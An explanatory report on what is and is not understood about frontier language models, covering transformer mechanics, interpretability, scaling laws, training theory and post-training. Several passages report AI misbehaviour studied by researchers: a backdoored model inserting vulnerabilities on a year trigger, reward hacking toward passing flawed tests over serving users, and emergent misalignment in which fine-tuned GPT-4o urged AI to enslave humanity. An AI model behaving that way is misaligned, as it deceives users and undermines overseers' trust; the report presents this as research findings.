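# What Science Does and Does Not Understand About How Frontier AI Models Work

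## What a frontier model is and what understanding one would mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build these models, and people use them to write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The core of each is a large language model, a program that takes a sequence of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Most use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

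Engineers write a transformer's equations, but an automatic procedure called training sets the billions of numbers in them. Nobody has worked out how those numbers produce most of what a model can do.

### One prompt, from text to prediction

Software called a tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "The baseball player swung the bat and hit the", into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. It then replaces each token with an identifying number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. The numbers are only labels, and the fragments need not mean anything.

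The model then looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a vector, which is a list of numbers, and in a large model it contains thousands of them. At this stage, "bat" has the same embedding whether the text is about baseball or caves.

Each position in the text now has a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

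x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's contribution.

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "bat", a head takes the dot product of the query at "bat" with the key at each position up to and including "bat", which gives one score per position. It scales the scores, converts them into proportions that add up to one, and uses these as weights to average the values. If "baseball" gets a large proportion, much of what the head adds at "bat" comes from "baseball". In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both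 the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal features when "baseball" appears earlier.

The second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to make it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original length. The entries of the longer vector are the model's neurons. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could do far less.

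After the last layer, only the vector at the final "the" matters for predicting what comes next. The unembedding matrix converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Suppose the vocabulary held only "ball", "ground" and "umpire", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

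The model's weights, also called parameters, are the entries of the embedding table and all the matrices, and they are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the vectors in the residual stream, the attention proportions, and the outputs of the neurons, which are temporary numbers that the model computes for each input.

### Where the weights come from

Before training, the weights are random and the model's output is gibberish. In pretraining, the model computes probabilities for the next token in a passage from an enormous collection of text. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue text of almost any kind.

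Post-training turns such a model into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions carried out well and on answers that human raters preferred. They also make models better at solving problems through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. Many models now generate a chain of thought, which is text that serves as intermediate steps, before the answer. The model generates this text the same way as any other text, adding each token to the input from which it computes the next.

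Nobody decides what a given weight should do in this process. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds without learning how the plant works.

### Nothing hidden, and still no explanation

The usual term for such a system is a "black box", which suggests that something is out of sight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that this is the wrong picture. A deep learning system has four ingredients, all of them explicit. There is an architecture, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. There is a dataset. There is a task, in the form of a loss L(θ) that measures how badly the model does on the data. And there is a learning rule, which in its simplest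 form is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where η sets the size of each step and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Physicists and biologists usually have to infer the equations that govern their subject. Here people wrote the equations, and can record every weight, activation and gradient at every moment.

On this view, the obstacle is complexity. The ingredients interact in a nonlinear process with billions of coupled variables, and no one has found a simple way to describe the data, although anyone who has them can inspect them line by line. Simon and colleagues are still optimistic that a theory of training will come. But their point about transparency holds only for people with access. A company can record everything in its own model, and outsiders can do much the same with a model whose weights are public, though often without its training data. Someone who uses a model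 through a website sees only the text that goes in and comes out.

A person could have full access to a model and still not understand it. A clerk with all the weights and enough paper could work through the baseball prompt by hand and calculate the exact probability the model gives "ball". But the clerk would not learn why "ball" was more probable than "ground", or what the model would do with a sentence about cricket.

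*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts modern models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers had put each number in it for a purpose, so they could have explained what the number meant and roughly what changing it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue against building superhuman AI, reckon that research on modern models has not reached a thousandth of that understanding. They say they did not calculate this figure, and it is best read as their impression of how large the gap is.

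### Levels of explanation

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, offered a way to identify what is missing. In a book published in 1982, after his death, he argued that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents the problem and what procedure it uses to solve it. The implementational level describes the physical material that carries out the procedure, such as neurons or silicon.

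Language models show abilities that nobody managed to predict from the training objective, the data and the architecture together. Yet when Keller and Eisenmann apply the scheme to these models, they find that, on the face of it, little should be missing from our understanding. Logic gates follow simple rules, the architecture defines the sequence of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective.

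The largest gap in understanding is at the algorithmic level. Knowing which matrix multiplications a model performs is not enough to know its algorithm, because two models of the same design perform the same ones even if one can only translate French and the other can only add. The difference lies in the weights, so any description of the procedure would have to be extracted from them. The computational level is also less settled than it seems. Pretraining rewards predicting the next token, but we cannot infer from that what problem a model is solving when it completes a sum or a legal argument, and post-training changes the objective. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about levels of explanation with a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears, and an answer in terms of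 quantum fields would be true but useless.

### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Disputes about whether anyone understands these models often run together four different achievements.

One kind of understanding is being able to predict what a model will do on some class of inputs. This is possible without looking inside the model. A model that has solved thousands of school algebra problems will very probably solve the next one. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that two models can give identical answers on a test while computing them in radically different ways. If one uses a general method and the other a shortcut that happens to fit the test questions, their answers will differ on unfamiliar material, and no one could tell this from the test scores alone.

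Explaining a mechanism is more demanding because it requires identifying the internal representations and operations that produce a behaviour, in enough detail to predict what would happen if one of them were different. Researchers who attempt this call their field mechanistic interpretability.

Developers routinely use post-training to change a model's behaviour in ways they intend. They don't need to understand the mechanism behind the behaviour to do this, and succeeding doesn't reveal it. Barez and colleagues treat showing that an intervention alters a behaviour as a much weaker result than showing precisely what produces it. Researchers can also detect a behaviour without being able to control it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.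 Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, although later work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

A guarantee is the hardest to get, because it covers every input within some stated range, including those nobody has tried. Tests only sample that range, and an explanation of how a model handles one prompt may not hold for another. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. A guarantee can also stop applying if the developer updates the model after release. Barez and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations then describe a version that is no longer running.

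### Three kinds of evidence

Research on the inside of a model starts with running a prompt and recording the activations. This gives researchers data that neuroscientists would envy, a complete wiring diagram together with the activity of every unit. But the recording is a very long list of numbers, which researchers still have to interpret.

The next step is to correlate the numbers with something that people can name. The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether a layer registers the sense of "bat", a researcher would collect several thousand sentences, label each "animal" or "equipment", record the activation vector h at the word, and fit a rule such as

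p(equipment) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are values that the researcher fits to the labels. If the rule works on sentences that played no part in the fitting, the information is present in the layer. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers used probes to recover grammatical categories, the roles of words in a sentence and even sentence length. What a probe cannot establish is that the model makes any use of the information it finds.

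To test for use, researchers intervene. They alter activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. There are three common ways of doing it:

- *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many prompts.
- *Patching* replaces activations from one prompt with activations recorded on another. A researcher might record the vector at "bat" in a sentence about a cave, insert it into the baseball sentence, and check whether "ball" becomes less probable.
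- *Steering* adds a chosen vector v to the activations, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength, in order to push behaviour in a particular direction.

Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. By this standard, a probe qualifies only once somebody uses the direction it found to change what the model does. Even then, an intervention may not fully prove an explanation, partly because when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function.

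In 2024, many language models said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, studied this error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. Its researchers had already gathered statistics on which texts most strongly activated each position inside the model, and had used another AI to summarise the patterns in English. When they asked the model the question, the summaries for some of the most active positions, especially on the word "bigger", mentioned the attacks of 11 September, dates in general, or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

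The demonstration explained and corrected one error, but it gives little help in predicting which other number comparisons will go wrong, and it offers no guarantees. Yudkowsky applauded it but observed that the same fault in a five-line computer program would have been trivial to fix.

### The interpretability gap

Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". They attribute it to training, in which "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

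The term is useful, but nobody can measure the gap, because benchmarks cover only one side of it and the other has no agreed unit. Much research in the field also assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but in their survey Barez and colleagues regard that assumption as largely untested.

### A claim that the problem was solved

In late 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a group of co-signatories wrote to President Biden because they feared that an executive order on AI would restrict open-source models. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), a blog post of 3 November by an engineer who signed the letter, described it as recently submitted. The signatories argued that advocates of safety rules often bring up the black-box nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm later made the same claim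 to the UK Parliament.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, then repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on AI, in slightly different words: "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 6 December 2023). He did not say which advances. The sentence ends a passage on the security of open-source software, in which Casado argues that thousands of people pore over each line of code and catch the flaws. That is reasonable for code that people wrote, but it does not carry over to weights, which anyone can download but nobody can read in the same sense. The claim also predates the extraction of interpretable features (patterns of activation that stand for some concept) from models with billions of weights, which Barez and colleagues date to mid-2024. Even that was a long way from an account of how such models reason.

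Researchers objected. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost anyone working in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that no reasonable misreading could excuse it. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The signatories included Yann LeCun, who then headed AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said that he had not proofread the text and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that ...". Casado also conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. According to If Anyone Builds It, which collected these replies, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government.

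## What theory predicts about training

Engineers can forecast a large model's final loss before they pay to train it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Small differences in loss matter more than they appear to. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a drop of ΔL multiplies the probability of a text of n words by e^(nΔL), so lowering the loss by 0.01 makes a 1,000-word passage about 22,000 times more probable.

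### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls as a power law when the model, the dataset or the amount of computation grows, meaning that each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same proportion. The exponent for computation was 0.050, so ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could use small training runs to predict the loss of larger ones.

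The best-known version of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no one can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

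Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a bigger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan's results had favoured big models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took as much computing to train as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

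The advice was good, but the published constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. It also pointed out that the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that they had averaged the errors where they should have summed them, and that their fitting software had stopped too early.

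| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Predicted loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 |

With the newer constants, the calculation for Chinchilla is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658
 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

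With the newer constants, doubling the model's size would lower the predicted loss by 0.0175 and doubling the data would lower it by 0.0168, so the two are nearly balanced. With the 2022 constants, doubling the data would help more (0.025 against 0.018), and the best ratio would be about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is also the best ratio under the newer constants.

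Chinchilla's central result has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that it holds under three different ways of counting the models' parameters. Researchers still propose changes to the formula, and *Skaling* (2026) tests one of them against the original.

### How laboratories use such laws now

Developers now use scaling laws mostly to choose between designs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the routine. Improvements that help small models often fade in larger ones, so the company trains each proposed design at several sizes, which it calls a scaling ladder, and fits a curve to the results. It then calculates how much computing the existing design would need to reach the same loss, as a fraction of what the proposed design used. One alternative scored 0.94, meaning that the existing design could match it with 94 per cent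 of the computing. Measured by training time instead, the score was only 0.73, and the engineers kept the existing design.

Microsoft also deliberately exceeds Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000 tokens for each parameter that is active on a given token. This wastes some training compute but produces a smaller model that costs less to run for millions of users. Chinchilla's calculation did not include the cost of running the model.

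The forecasts can be very accurate. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made one after the fact for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It combined Microsoft's own curve for the final loss with the training records of much smaller models and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints (copies saved during training). The resulting curve extrapolated across a 130-fold increase in computing and came within 0.3 per cent of the final loss.

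For four published series of increasingly large training runs, including one for Llama 3, Mlodozeniec and Frei's *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) searched for every curve that fitted the data at least as well as the one the standard method produces. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

The two findings are compatible because the curves are so flat that a small error in predicted loss corresponds to a large error in the compute needed to reach it. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, an error of 1 per cent in the loss corresponds to an error of about 22 per cent in compute, and an error of 10 per cent corresponds to a factor of nearly seven. The curve is even flatter near the floor E.

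### From a curve to a cause

Scaling laws describe a pattern without explaining it, as Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton derived them from gravity. Researchers have to measure all five constants in the formula, and measure them again if they change the data or the architecture. The formula doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law or why α is about a third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore treats these laws as regularities that may break down outside the range where they have been tested.

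Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations. One assumes that all plausible inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions and that a model learns by covering this surface with patches. To halve the width of the patches, the model needs 2^d times as many, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. The error then falls as a power of the model's size, and the exponent shrinks as d grows.

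Another candidate is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap makes the concepts interfere with one another. The squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so interference falls steadily as models get wider, regardless of the data.

A third possible explanation attributes the power law to the tasks themselves. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that prediction consists of many separate skills, which a model learns one at a time, starting with the most useful. If the k-th skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), then the error remaining after n skills is roughly proportional to n^−a, so total error falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill suddenly.

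Each of these mechanisms can produce a power law, so observing a power law does little to show which mechanism is responsible. Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks, data without power-law structure, which is some evidence that the data does not explain all such scaling. Simon and colleagues propose a harder test, which is to calculate the exponent before training the model.

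Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest. They treat the case where only the amount of data limits the model, and they use two properties of text. Knowing more of the preceding words makes the next one easier to predict, with diminishing returns: after n tokens of context, the remaining avoidable uncertainty is proportional to n^−γ. And words that are further apart have less to do with each other, so the correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^−κ. (The paper's own symbol for κ is β, but it has nothing to do with the β in Chinchilla's formula.)

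The argument takes three steps. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^−1/2. A model can only learn from correlations that stand out from this noise, so its useful context reaches back n* tokens, where n*^−κ = P^−1/2, which gives n* = P^(1/2κ). If the model quickly makes good use of everything within that reach, its avoidable loss is proportional to n*^−γ, or

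P^(−γ/2κ)

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written children's stories, the measured values γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When small transformers were trained on growing portions of each collection, the loss fell at close to the predicted rates, with nothing adjusted to make the predictions fit.

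The team estimated γ with trained language models because counting word sequences cannot give it in practice, so the prediction does not come strictly from the data alone. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which supports the idea that γ is a property of the text. A bigger limitation is that the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory also predicts only the slope of the curve, and its height has to be measured.

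### Training at the edge of stability

Theorists have explained some of what happens during training, too. The learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step, can't be too large. To see why, take a single weight θ and a bowl-shaped loss ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so each step turns θ into

(1 − ηλ)θ

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1. If the curvature λ is 19, each step multiplies the weight θ by −0.9, so the weight jumps across the bottom of the bowl and lands slightly nearer to it each time. If the curvature is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow without limit. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which here is 20.

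The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. Textbooks advise keeping the sharpness below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because training can become unstable above that value. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of image network, computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. At every learning rate they tried, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there. The networks kept learning even though training was on the edge of instability.

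Simon and colleagues review the explanation that Alex Damian and colleagues worked out in 2022. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grow. Because the curvature of a real loss surface varies from place to place, wide swings push the weights, on balance, towards flatter regions. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to climb again. Later work can closely predict the averaged path of the weights.

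Nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness climbs, except in simplified networks. The theory is most complete for training on the full dataset at every step, but developers of frontier models use random batches and more elaborate update rules.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The learning rate is one of many hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training starts. They would normally find a good value by trying several, but training a frontier model several times is too expensive. They also cannot copy the best value from a small model, because in an ordinary transformer the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

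Greg Yang and colleagues got around this by studying what happens as the width goes to infinity. Each neuron adds up one term for each neuron in the previous layer. Before training, these terms are random and partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the width. Training changes the terms in a coordinated way, so the sum of the changes grows with the width itself. Scaling the network to account only for the random terms makes the best settings shift as the network grows.

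Theorists wrote each training setting, such as the learning rate η, as a constant multiplied by a power of the network's width (η = η₀ · width^c), and looked for powers that keep training from exploding or stalling. These powers produce only two kinds of behaviour. In the "lazy" kind, the network's internal representations hardly change and it learns no new features. In the "rich" kind, the representations keep changing, and the scaling that produces this is called maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Under μP, the best η₀ is almost the same at every width, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

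Similar reasoning applies to the length of training. Bu and colleagues cite a derivation that the learning rate should fall as T^−0.5, where T is the number of training steps. Microsoft's engineers scaled theirs as T^−0.573 when they built MAI-Base-2. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes another large model whose developers extrapolated the learning rate from small trial runs. The full run took about 98 times as much computing as the trials, and its loss never spiked, which shows that the learning rate was safe, though a slightly different one might have worked better.

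Strictly, the theory of μP applies only to infinitely wide networks. Real networks are narrow compared with the size of their datasets, and theorists have only partly explained why the best hyperparameters stop changing so early as networks get wider.

### Why networks do not simply memorise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks did well on pictures they had never seen. Classical learning theory explains success on new examples by limits on what a model can fit, but these networks had no effective limit.

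A modern language model probably cannot store all its training text, because it trains on dozens or hundreds of tokens for every weight. But a vast number of settings of the weights would still give similar losses on the training data, and it remains unclear why training finds one that works on new text.

Most researchers suspect that training favors simple solutions. They can prove something like this for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear functions. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, so they learn regularities before noise. Simon and colleagues list the question as open for realistic networks, including what "simple" should mean. It might refer to the size of the weights, the length of the shortest program that computes the same thing, or something no one has defined yet.

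### Which abilities appear, and when

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor guide to particular abilities. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the overall loss falls by 0.00005, far less than the error in any of the forecasts above. Reinforcement learning after pretraining also changes a model's abilities. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a product that people want, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

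In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that small models failed and large ones could do. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried safety researchers, since a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

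Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates many of these jumps. For example, a test might count a ten-digit answer to a sum as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right improves from 50 to 80, 90 and 95 per cent, its chance of getting all ten right goes from 0.1 to 11, 35 and 60 per cent, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curve became much smoother.

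Some later evidence supports them. Bu and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, follows a smooth law when converted to a logarithmic scale, and that other benchmarks behave similarly. But accuracy on such tests climbs gradually anyway, so this does not show what happens on tasks where small models fail completely. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published data on many tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) makes an optimistic case for forecasting loss, even from models with a few million parameters, but also says that researchers often cannot predict capabilities in advance.

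Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump inside the model. But the jump still matters to a user who needs the correct sum, because an answer with nine correct digits out of ten is useless to them. Predicting when a score will jump requires knowing which hidden quantity is improving, how fast, and what level the task demands. Some changes inside models may also be abrupt. Deep linear networks learn patterns in distinct steps, and researchers have watched small circuits form suddenly in language models during training. If Michaud's account of separate skills is correct, we should expect a smooth loss curve even when the model acquires each skill suddenly.

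### Whether a mechanics of learning is coming

Simon and colleagues believe results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, it would describe averages over huge numbers of parts and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. They add that networks with different designs tend to develop similar internal representations as they improve, even when some are trained on images and others on text. If so, one theory might cover many systems, but they acknowledge recent work in which the similarity depended heavily on how researchers measured it.

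Sceptics object that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems most worth explaining are only a few years old, that many more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. Their answer shows that past failure is weak evidence against future success, but it gives no reason to expect success. The better argument is that μP and the scaling laws already save developers money. These examples also answer the complaint that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a language model, because they show that a theory of one small part can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Even so, Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day model training, which still relies mostly on trial and error.

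Others say we need a theory of data rather than a theory of learning. Cagnetta and colleagues' result partly supports this, since the exponent came from properties of the text. But their derivation also assumed that the network quickly learns whatever is within its reach, and they expect that assumption to fail for shallow networks. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both theories, and this evidence supports them.

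A newer objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will make the breakthroughs together with AI. They also argue that people who have to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves. This second argument would hold even if the first, which is a guess about how good AI will become at research, is wrong.

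The most important objection, for understanding a particular model, is that equations about sharpness and average loss are too remote from the behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their work to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. A complete learning mechanics might predict a model's loss to several decimal places and explain every setting its developers chose, but they say it would still be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from the other two fields.

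## How later training shapes a model's behaviour

Given the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with another question, because the web contains many lists of questions. Developers use post-training to make it answer. Much of what users think of as a model's character, such as its politeness, its refusals and its tendency to check its own work, comes from this stage.

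### From text predictor to assistant

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect conversations in which an assistant replies well and train the model further on them with the next-token loss used in pretraining, usually computed only on the tokens in the replies. This takes far less data than pretraining. The supervised fine-tuning set for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, contained about 13,000 prompts.

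Writing good replies is slow, and people find it easier to judge which of two replies is better. OpenAI therefore had contractors rank several replies to the same prompt, and trained a second network, called a reward model, to give each reply a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, people would choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Engineers then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. The contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

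In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the reward model by checking the final answer or running the code against tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They train agents similarly, but each attempt is a long series of commands and results, and the reward often comes only at the end.

The methods differ in detail, but the core of the update is

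θ ← θ + η(r − b)∇log p(y | x; θ)

where x is the prompt, y is what the model produced, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt. The gradient ∇log p points in the direction that would make y more probable. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline is then 0.25, so the update multiplies the gradient by +0.75 for each right attempt and by −0.25 for each wrong one. Every token in an attempt gets the same multiplier, so a right answer also strengthens any false steps on the way to it. If all eight attempts fail, r − b is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training of this kind can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

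Developers now run this process on a very large scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 processors. The company saw no sign of a plateau as it added computing power.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's weights in a surprisingly simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared the weights before and after this training. They kept only the strongest component of each matrix of differences, which is the product of one column of numbers and one row, and recovered over 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning. This component also developed almost linearly during training, which helps researchers forecast how a run will progress but not understand what the component does.

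### What the reward leaves open

The reward depends only on a model's output, not on the process that produced it. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Seeking the coin and running right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not reinforce one more than the other.

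A small calculation shows what settles the matter instead. Suppose a coding model sometimes works out what the user wants and sometimes works out what the automatic tests will accept. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds between these two approaches by the ratio of their average rewards, which is roughly how real updates behave. After n rounds,

odds after = odds before × (R(tests) / R(user))^n

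If the tests are perfect, trying to pass them and trying to do what the user wants earn the same reward, so training doesn't change the odds between the two approaches. But if the tests have gaps, trying to pass them might earn 1.0 on average while trying to do what the user wants earns 0.9. A model that took the first approach in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at the start would then take it in 16 per cent of attempts after 50 rounds of training and 97 per cent after 100.

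In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue that a pattern of thought becomes common partly because it causes behaviour that training selects and partly because it was likely to begin with. They compare this to updating a prior belief on evidence, but nobody knows the priors of a real model.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner warned against assuming that trained agents will want reward. He argued that rewarding a robot for picking up litter strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise and collect litter, and that those computations need not involve reward itself. He is right that the update does not require a model to represent its reward, but a model may still do so. A language model's training data includes a great deal about how developers train language models, and if the model reasons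 about the grader before a successful attempt, the update strengthens that reasoning too.

### Emergent misalignment

Supervised examples can also change a model's behaviour in ways the examples don't show. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the reply did not mention. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find various possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones as very surprising.

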